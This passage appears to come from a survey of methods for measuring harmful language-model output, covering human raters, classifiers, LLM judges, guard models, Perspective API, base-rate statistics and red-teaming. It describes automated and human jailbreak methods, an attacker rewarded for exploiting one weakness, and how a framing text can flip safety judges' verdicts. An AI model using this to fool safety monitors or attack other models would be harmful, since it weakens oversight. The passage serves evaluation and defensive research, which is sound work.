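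Reading is also slow and tiring. The median DICES rater spent about two minutes on each conversation, or nearly 12 hours for all 350. A competition run by one of the practitioners produced more than two million chats, which would take about 67,000 hours to read once at the same pace. Tired or bored readers may skim, and those paid per item have a reason to hurry. Testers can limit this by keeping sessions short, and can check for it by timing each label and planting harmful outputs throughout the review.

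Reading abuse, threats or descriptions of self-harm for hours can also distress reviewers. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022) includes people who handle harmful text among those it can hurt, and proposes a standard way for researchers to document the risks and how they addressed them. Reviewers should know what material to expect before they agree to take part, and they should be able to skip an output or stop without losing pay. Skipped outputs need their own label, because counting them as harmless would hide some of the worst material.

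### Authors' own checks in research papers

Authors who use or release a collection of text, including text written by language models, often state in their papers that they read some of it and found nothing offensive or identifying. They do this partly because of a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for major conferences on language technology. Authors use the checklist to report whether they discussed how they checked for offensive content and for information that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", and how they protected such information. The guidance gives running a script and reading a sample by hand as example checks. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, but the organisers reject papers without review if the authors systematically fail to provide either the relevant sections or a justification.

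The completed checklists used to be visible only to reviewers. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review announced that they would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP, one of the main conferences. Outsiders can now see what the authors answered, but not necessarily how thorough the check was.

The checklist question about offensive and identifying content doesn't specifically cover how many items the authors read, how they chose them, what they counted as offensive, or how many people read each item. Another part of the checklist covers human annotators' instructions, recruitment, pay and demographics, but authors who did the reading themselves may not think it applies to them.

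These omissions make a short statement hard to interpret. Finding no problems in 50 outputs is much weaker evidence than finding none in 5,000, and the first 50 in a file are weaker evidence than 50 chosen at random. An author may not recognise an insult in another language or dialect. Someone reading for offensive content may overlook a real patient's name because it looks ordinary. Authors also have an interest in finding nothing, because a problem would mean more work before they could publish.

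A second reader doesn't help much if neither reader flags anything. Their raw agreement is then 100 percent, but kappa is undefined because the expected agreement is also 100 percent, and the overlap estimate is undefined because it becomes 0 × 0 / 0. Two careful readers of harmless text could produce this result, and so could two people who barely looked at the text. Planted examples can help distinguish these cases.

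A more informative statement might read, "Two people who are not authors independently read 400 outputs, drawn at random from 20,000, using the guideline in the appendix. They flagged none of the 400, and each found at least 17 of the 20 harmful examples we had mixed in. We also ran a scanner for personal information over all 20,000 outputs and looked up every full name it found."

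## Automated classifiers and LLM judges

One person would need more than 3,300 hours to read 100,000 outputs at two minutes each, so most testers use software to label them. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used LLM judges, 14 matched replies against a list of refusal phrases and 13 used human labels. Some papers combined several methods.

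### How each type reaches a verdict

The simplest detector flags any output that contains a word or phrase from a list. Red-teamers often do the reverse and count a reply as harmful if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, including "I cannot", "never" and "is not". Abusive text that includes the word "never" therefore counts as a refusal, and a harmless answer to a different question can count as harmful.

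A trained classifier learns from thousands of comments that people have labeled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. For a new text, the classifier computes a number z and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). It can learn toxic combinations of words that nobody would think to list, but it can also learn misleading patterns in the training data. If most training comments that mention gay people are abusive, the word "gay" will raise the score of a harmless sentence.

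A guard model is a language model trained further to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of categories, such as violence or hate. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by a category. A tester can also compute a score from the probabilities of the two answers, using P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)). According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, training sets grew from about 14,000 examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for the Chinese model Qwen3Guard in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can also apply categories that the tester writes, and it explains its verdicts.

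An LLM judge needs no special training. The tester writes a prompt containing the criterion, the reply and the format for the verdict, so a judge is the easiest detector to adapt to a new criterion. It is also the easiest to use without any criterion. For example, Wan and colleagues tried a published prompt that simply instructs the judge to rate the text's "destructiveness or degree of harm" from 1 to 5.

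### What the detector sees

That prompt also leaves out the user's request. OpenAI's moderation tool lacks the request too when a tester gives it only the reply, while Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier receive both. Without the request, a detector has as much trouble interpreting "Yes, all of them" as a human reader would. It may also flag a refusal for naming the weapon that the user asked about. With the request included, the detector may instead flag a harmless reply because the question was hateful. A tester can check for this by pairing hateful questions with plain refusals and counting the flags.

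Some detectors read only the beginning of a reply, so they would miss an insult at the end of a long story. Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation did not mention. Wan and colleagues gave the HarmBench classifier only the first 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words.

### Thresholds and confidence

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which an output counts as harmful. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful outputs through. Qwen3Guard involves a similar choice because its middle label, "controversial", can be counted as safe or unsafe. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the version with 4 billion parameters caught 82 percent of harmful replies when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 74 percent when it didn't. The stricter setting can also cause many more false alarms.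 Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a smaller version on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, in eleven languages. In ten of them, it flagged 40 to 50 percent of the sentences when only the "unsafe" label counted, and 78 to 85 percent when "controversial" counted too.

How much the threshold changes the measured harm rate depends on how a detector spreads its scores. With the 1-to-5 judge, Wan and colleagues measured a harm rate of 4.6 percent when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3 percent when only a 5 did. With another judge, which scored replies from 0 to 10, the measured rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 percent at every threshold they tried, because almost all its scores were near 0 or 10.

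Detectors often give scores that look like probabilities but aren't reliable ones. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, used six general language models as judges on about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. The standard correction divides the log-odds of each verdict, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant fitted to labelled examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best constant was 9, which lowers a confidence of 99 percent (log-odds of about 4.6) to 62 percent (log-odds of about 0.51). Across the six models, the correction cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of what it had been. It changed no verdicts, because a probability above one half stays above one half after the division.

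A model's confidence can still help a tester decide which texts people should read. When Hu set aside the half of the texts on which Gemma 2 9B was least confident, the model's error rate on the rest was 8 percent, compared with 17 percent on all the texts. The method worked less well for OLMo 2 7B, which was wrong on 25 percent of the texts it was most confident about.

No threshold helps if harmful and harmless outputs get similar scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on red-teaming outputs. For attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 (random guessing gives 0.5). These outputs were unusually hard because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore suggests that judges can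 be unreliable on borderline outputs from attacks, but it is little evidence of their accuracy on ordinary conversations.

### The Perspective API

For almost a decade, the standard detector for offensive text was Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It was free, responded in a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment sections of publishers such as the New York Times. Researchers built it into widely used tests of language models, and kept using it partly because earlier papers had used it.

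Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it alongside other systems, and 18 critiqued it. The remaining 140 used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data.

Perspective scored each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so identical words got the same score whether they were a joke between friends or an attack by a stranger. Its scores also varied by language in ways that nobody outside Jigsaw could explain. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

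Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a full list of changes. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in another benchmark. A model could therefore appear safer than one tested a year earlier simply because the detector had changed.

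The third problem was that the meaning of a score depended on how common toxic texts were. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a far higher share than in most real collections. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 7 to 3. If only 1 percent of texts were toxic, the same evidence would give odds of 7 to 297, or a chance of about 2 percent. Many papers still used 0.7 as a fixed boundary between toxic and harmless texts, often without reporting it.

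These errors were hard to notice because developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on it. Perspective tended to over-flag African American English and posts by LGBTQ people, so filtering removed more of that writing, and developers couldn't see the loss in the final grades. Jigsaw deserves some credit for openness, since it published the finding that its classifier treated "I am a gay man" as toxic and ran a public competition to reduce such bias. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective's faults are better documented than those of its closed competitors and may not be worse.

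Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that users will get no direct help moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat old measurements made with Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record.

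The obvious replacements share some of its faults. Detoxify, a free classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages. Its scores also bunch near the top of the scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found that this bunching distorted statistics about the worst outputs of four language models, so a score of 0.99 doesn't reliably indicate a much worse output than 0.95. OpenAI's moderation tool is also free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated classifier that anyone can download and keep in a fixed version.

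### Eight detectors on the same replies

Most red-teaming papers do not develop their own definition of harm. In Wan and colleagues' review, five papers did, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the decision to an existing model, and 23 gave no definition. A detector's built-in criterion then determines the result, even if the researchers never examined it.

The team compared eight detectors from those papers on 1,040 replies. The replies came from an automated attack that put the same 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a human annotator labelled 48 of the replies harmful. The four judges in the table below are all GPT-4o with different prompts.

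| Detector | Llama 2 harm rate | Llama 3 harm rate | Missed, of 48 | False alarms | Kappa with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| Judge, 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
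| Judge, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Judge, 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Judge, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

A detector can produce a plausible harm rate and still be poor at identifying harmful replies. The 1-to-5 judge flagged 48 replies, the same number as the human, but a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's tool flagged 58 replies, or 5.6 percent, close to the human's 4.6 percent, but only 13 of those flags were correct. The rates were close because the tool's 35 misses nearly offset its 45 false alarms, which might not happen on another set of replies.

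Many of the errors occurred because the detector's categories did not match the requests. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for it. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the model did what the user asked, but 14 of the 16 harmful Llama 3 replies it missed also involved misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The team tried a toxicity classifier as a ninth detector but left it out of the comparison. It flagged three replies, none of them among the 48, because instructions for a crime can be written in polite language.

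The choice of detector could also reverse the comparison between the two models. Llama 3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier and more dangerous under OpenAI's tool, while the human labels showed no clear difference. Only the gap measured by OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so a significance test would have favored the result from the least accurate detector. Larger differences were more robust. Under all eight detectors, a second attack, which disables a model's tendency to refuse, worked far better than the first.

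The kappas measure agreement with one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Another annotator might have ranked the detectors differently. The two Llama models date from 2023 and 2024. All the requests were in English and came from one dataset, and GPT-4o was the only judge model. The team also ran Llama Guard 3 without its usual list of categories. The exact rates therefore don't carry over to current systems, but the mismatches in criteria don't depend on a model's age. For example, a detector without a misinformation category will tend to miss misinformation from any model.

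### Guard models compared with general models

Guard models usually raise fewer false alarms than general models acting as judges. The six general models that Hu tested wrongly flagged 33 percent of harmless texts on average, and all four guard models did better. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34 percent of harmful texts and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50 percent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the texts it missed fell outside that policy. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma flagged just 6 percent of English prompts related to misinformation, and none in Igbo.

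The general models erred in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10 percent and missed 54 percent. The same chatbot would therefore look dangerous or safe depending on which model graded it. A newer guard model isn't necessarily better. According to *RealGuard*, Llama Guard 4 found 53 percent of harmful replies across several benchmarks, about the same as Llama Guard 3. In an earlier test on 600 human-labelled replies, Chu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 and 3 were about 80 percent accurate, while the first Llama Guard and Perspective were less than 73 percent accurate.

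*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports that LLM judges recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

### Results by language

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether models could allow harmless sentences that look hateful, such as those that quote hate to oppose it, and still catch implicit hate, which contains no slurs, swearing or open insults. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. The table gives the results for two guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

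| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Qwen3Guard flags little Hindi of any kind, including hate against Hindi speakers, so a tester who looked only at false alarms would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. A word list matched nothing in the Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in a different script.

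Larger models widened the gap between languages. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and not at all in Hindi. PolyGuard did no better in these two languages, although its developers had trained it on both. Individual native speakers achieved the equivalent of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so it was possible to judge the sentences.

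These sentences are much harder than ordinary text, and the guard models are mainly meant to screen requests to chatbots, so error rates in normal use are probably lower. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds safety tools. Still, *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, supports the general pattern and describes English results as a "deceptive ceiling".

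Comparing a detector's error rates across languages requires large samples. If a detector had the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages and a tester used 100 sentences for each, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates. With 400 sentences each, the gap would still be almost 5 points.

### Long outputs

Guard models also miss more harmful text when it makes up a small part of a long document. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that guard models' average sensitivity fell by 50 percentage points as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, while specificity fell by only about one point. Most of the loss came from dilution, the small share of harmful text, rather than from length itself. The guard models caught 84 percent of cases when at least half of a reply was harmful, but 34 percent when less than 0.5 percent was.

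Testers can reduce dilution by splitting a long output into chunks and checking each one. Chu and colleagues found that this recovered much, but not all, of the lost sensitivity. Splitting also creates more chances for false alarms. If a detector wrongly and independently flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of harmless outputs with 20 chunks. Splitting can also separate a quoted slur from the sentence that condemns it, so the chunks should overlap and someone should check the flagged ones in context.

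### Biases in judges

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists four biases that matter for safety tests. LLM judges may prefer answers in a particular position, longer answers, neatly formatted answers, or answers like their own. Position matters most when a judge compares two replies, but it can also affect a verdict on a single reply. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag" in tests of four models on three datasets. In four of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the swap changed the model's errors from mostly false alarms to mostly missed harm, or the reverse.

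Tone can also sway a judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a short framing text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies. The verdicts of most of the eight detectors they tested barely changed, but with the most effective framing, GPT-4o-mini changed 20 percent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". A different rubric, which told the same model to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, reduced this to under 2 percent. Testers can check for this effect by adding a polite disclaimer to outputs with known labels and seeing whether the verdicts change.

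Judges are also inconsistent from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which covers general quality judgements as well as safety, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. Repetition removes only random errors, and in the framing experiment a majority vote over three verdicts left most of the wrong verdicts in place.

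### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, so precision is about 8 percent.

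The same detector would have higher precision in a test with more harmful outputs. If 10,000 of the 100,000 were harmful, it would raise 9,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, for a precision of 91 percent. A precision figure from a red-teaming dataset therefore can't be applied to ordinary conversations. To reach even 50 percent precision in the original example, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.91 percent.

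The detectors in Hu's comparison are well short of that. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest false-alarm rate of the general models, at 5.7 percent, and caught 75 percent of harmful texts. On the 100,000 outputs, it would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag about 5,700, a precision of 1.3 percent. Ordinary conversations should cause fewer false alarms, since some of the test texts were chosen to be confusing, but the rate would have to be far lower for most flags to be correct.

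Total error is also a misleading measure when harm is rare. Hu scores a detector by its weighted error, (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the prevalence of harmful texts and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. If the two errors count equally and 5 percent of texts are harmful, OLMo 2 has the lowest weighted error of the six open general models, about 0.12, even though it misses more than half of the harmful texts. A program that never flagged anything would score better, at 0.05. Testers who care about rare harms need to give misses much more weight, or set a minimum sensitivity before they compare false alarms.

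A detector with low precision can still be useful. Reading the 1,089 flagged outputs at two minutes each would take about 36 hours, compared with more than 3,300 for the whole set, and would uncover 90 of the 100 harmful outputs. But reporting the share of flagged outputs as the rate of harm would be a serious mistake, since that share, 1.1 percent, is almost 11 times the true rate. Correcting it requires an estimate of the detector's errors on the same kind of output.

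A second detector could shorten the reading further, though real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the two would both flag 81 of the 90 harmful outputs and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, raising precision to 89 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that contradicted the human labels, and that when three judges misjudged an output, the fourth was much less accurate than usual. An output that both detectors flag is therefore worth reading first, but people still need to check a sample of the outputs on which the detectors agree.

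## Red-teaming, the search for inputs that produce harm

A detector can flag only the outputs it receives, and a rare harm may take months to turn up in ordinary use. Red-teamers try to find it sooner by choosing inputs that are likely to cause it. In 2016 Microsoft had to take down its chatbot Tay because users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Red-teaming before release might have found the weakness.

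Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Its members have posed to chatbots as people who are grieving or thinking about self-harm. The team thinks a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who tricked the system. These non-hostile conversations still count as red-teaming because the testers chose the situations for their risk instead of sampling them from real use.

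Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark's fixed list of prompts makes models easy to compare, but it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. Red-teaming takes more human effort and can uncover new kinds of harm, which testers can then add to a benchmark.

### Human red-teams

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Some organisers picked experts in fields such as law, healthcare and national security. Others recruited a crowd of paid online workers or visitors to a live event. Two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release, whereas crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task.

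Short sessions affect what people look for. Some crowd members kept provoking the same type of harm because it was easy, so harder types may have gone untested. Testers probably look for insults more than privacy leaks, since they can recognise an insult at once but have to find out whose phone number a chatbot has given.

Incentives can also affect which failures testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 human and 190 automated exercises and methods. Organisers of the human ones offered fixed pay or prize money, or appealed to people's wish to make AI safer. A prize for the most successes rewards testers for exploiting one weakness repeatedly, so organisers who want variety should reward new kinds of failure.

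Instructions to testers ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of harms with a definition for each. Many also limited what testers could do. A search for privacy leaks needs such limits, for example a rule that testers may ask only about invented people or volunteers.

Testers should save every attempt, including the failures, because nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone. The record should include the whole conversation, the model version, the settings and the instructions. Microsoft's team also records what kind of user the tester was playing, the steps needed to reproduce the result, and its likely impact. Public records usually contain much less. Of the six exercises in the 2024 paper, one led to the release of all 38,961 attacks, and three produced no public examples.

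### The automated loop

In the simplest form of automated red-teaming, an attacking language model writes many inputs and a detector checks the target model's replies. In adaptive forms, the detector's verdicts also help the attacking model write inputs that are more likely to produce harm.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model that wrote 16 inputs for each harmful request. Each input earned a reward of 1 if a classifier judged the reply harmful and 0 if not. To score each input, the training software subtracted the average of the 16 rewards from the input's reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 inputs succeeded, each success scored about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then made the model more likely to write inputs like the successful ones. If all 16 failed, every score was zero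 and the model learned nothing from that request.

This reward doesn't encourage variety. Tava ran the training three times and tested the attacker on 26 other requests. Its success rate on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, but the variety of its inputs fell to 61 to 63 percent of its original level. Variety here means the average distance between numerical representations of the inputs written for the same request. The drop took time, and in two of the runs variety increased at first. Tava chose to stop training after seeing results that already showed a drop in variety, so the direction of the change is more certain than its exact size.

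*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) extends the loop to goals that the tester describes in ordinary language and that the attacker was not trained on. The paper uses automated detectors to grade the results, although it acknowledges that human grading would have been better. For some of the new goals, only a specialist could have told whether a reply was harmful.

### Half a million questions for a 2022 chatbot

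The DeepMind experiments by Perez and colleagues are an early example of the loop. The team had a language model continue the text "List of questions to ask someone" until it had written 500,000 different questions. They put these to the chatbot and used a classifier to check the replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 percent, as offensive.

The team then trained the question-writing model with rewards for provoking offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40 percent of the time. But 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. A stronger penalty for departing from the question-writing model's original way of writing kept the questions more varied, but they provoked fewer offensive replies.

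These figures count the classifier's flags, not confirmed harms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless replies, about 9,800 of the 18,444 flags would be false. Perez and colleagues recommend that when a detector raises many false alarms, testers treat its flags only as candidates for further checks.

The automated questions exposed failures that paid human adversaries had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 appeared nowhere in an earlier dataset of questions from those adversaries. In that dataset, 36 percent of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the first automated set.

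The team searched the replies to the same 500,000 questions for leaked training data. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained a run of 13 words that also appeared in the training text. They found 1,709 such replies, or 0.34 percent. In 821 of them, the chatbot reproduced a passage that occurred only once in the training data.

Matching 13 words detects copying, but much of the copied text is not private. In 106 cases the chatbot was answering a request for a quotation. In another, it copied a blogger's list of favourite books and presented it as its own. The test also misses most contact details because they are shorter than 13 words, so the team searched for those separately.

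### Why a success rate is not a prevalence

Researchers usually summarize a red-teaming exercise by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a detector counts as having produced harm. Wan and colleagues found this measure in 66 of the 76 papers they reviewed. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of a model's replies that are harmful in ordinary use.

Success rates depend on the questions as well as the model being tested. In the DeepMind results, the rate was 3.7 percent with one set of questions and more than 40 percent with another, although the chatbot and the classifier were the same. The whole rise of 58 to 81 points for Tava's attacker also came from tests against an unchanged target model.

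Even the lower figure does not measure prevalence, the share of real users' messages that get an offensive reply, because a language model wrote the questions and real users ask different ones. Suppose questions about being invisible make up one in 1,000 of users' messages and get an offensive reply 40 percent of the time, while all other messages get one 0.5 percent of the time. The prevalence would be 0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.54 percent. If such questions made up one message in ten, it would be about 4.5 percent. A red team can measure the 40 percent rate, but only data on real use can show how common such questions are.

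### When two success rates can be compared

Testers also use success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method works better. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a claim is sound if it meets two conditions. They give the example of a medical trial that measures survival after three years for the old treatment and after two years for the new one, which would be an unfair comparison however many patients took part.

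Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. To check this, testers need to write down what counts as success, what population of harmful requests their prompts represent, and what the attacker may do. They also need to state how many attempts the attacker gets at each request and how the results combine into one verdict.

A published study of Llama 2 13B Chat did not meet this condition. It reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The study's team drew 392 replies to each request with its own method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but drew only one reply per request with the rival method.

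The study credited its method's success partly to the choice of decoding settings, such as a higher temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 and found that, with one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. With 49 replies per request, the rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others.

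Small chances matter a great deal over many attempts. Suppose one request succeeds 40 percent of the time and another never does. Their average chance of succeeding at least once is 20 percent with one attempt each and 50 percent with 49, because only the first can succeed. If the chances are 36 and 4 percent instead, the average is still 20 percent with one attempt each, but it rises to 93 percent with 49, because the second request then has an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

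The second condition, measurement validity, requires the prompts and the detector to measure the intended quantities. Prompts that only look harmful violate this condition, as does a detector that makes different errors on different models. One research team noticed that its judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Errors can also vary between attack methods, because some methods produce garbled or invented replies that judges wrongly count as successes. Testers therefore need to check a judge separately for each method as well as for each model.

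Their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that only collects examples. A developer can still usefully compare two versions of a model by using the same prompts and number of attempts for each, and by checking the detector against human labels on both versions' outputs.

The attackers' instructions also have to match. In the 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues took five real instruction texts from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and the team ran them against five open models and got 20,812 usable results.

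Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1 versus 18.7 percent). More specific instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6 to 12.5 percent, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best.

In the team's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17 percent success rate to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively. Two teams with different instructions could therefore report different success rates for equally safe models.

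The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm because they rest on only five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were language models, and people may respond differently to the same instructions.

### People and machines compared

Recent comparisons have had mixed results on whether people or machines are better at provoking harmful output. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates than people on most of the challenges, though people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning.

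Human testers outperformed automated methods in another study, according to a referee's report reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). Against one model with added defences, humans succeeded 51.7 percent of the time and a combination of automated methods 8.3 percent. Against another, the figures were 87.9 and 68.3 percent. The referee links the humans' success to their use of multi-turn conversations. These figures are second-hand, and by the standards of Chouldechova and colleagues, the comparison is fair only if both sides had the same number of attempts.

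Other evidence suggests that people and automated systems find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, while automated systems miss some strategies that people have found. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system had a success rate of 75 percent with only human-designed attack methods and 78 percent with only machine-designed ones. With both, its success rate was 82 percent according to the paper's table and 86 percent according to the paper's text.

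The gain from combining them is modest, but a success rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses a search has found, which usually matters more for a harm check. Microsoft's team uses automation to try many variations and relies on people to choose the risks, design new tests and judge replies in specialised fields such as medicine.

### What 22 practitioners reported

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found two views of red-teaming among the 22 people they interviewed. Twenty saw it as a search through a huge space of possible inputs, and judged their work by its success rate and how much of the space it covered. The other two, who had a background in language processing, saw it as detecting offensive or contradictory content, with correct labels fixed in advance.

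Nineteen of the 22 practitioners tested only single exchanges, so they would miss harm that develops over a conversation. Their findings also varied by language. When one practitioner asked a model whether using a mobile phone for a long time would harm their eyesight, the English reply was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to keep using the phone.

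Ten practitioners reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Some narrowed the scope further. One focused on illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe, a choice that would leave false claims about real people largely untested. Another found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions in a dataset were rewordings of the same few. A third, who had organised red-teaming competitions, said of such datasets, "You can never say this is representative", because new risks and attacks keep appearing.

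Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies work. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red-teaming in companies competes for time with other work in a product's release schedule. The work is also increasingly spread across teams that include policy analysts and product managers, who may not know the technical vocabulary.

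### What a hit proves and what a failed search leaves open

One harmful reply, once a person has confirmed that it meets the criterion, refutes a claim that the tested system never produces that harm. The result applies only to the version and settings tested. Experts sometimes test a model without its safety guardrails, for example, and a harmful reply there doesn't show that the public version would give the same reply.

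Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a tester who finds an input that produces harm may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other inputs would work too. Repeating the input can show how likely the harm is. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team submitted each prompt 50 times and counted the results.

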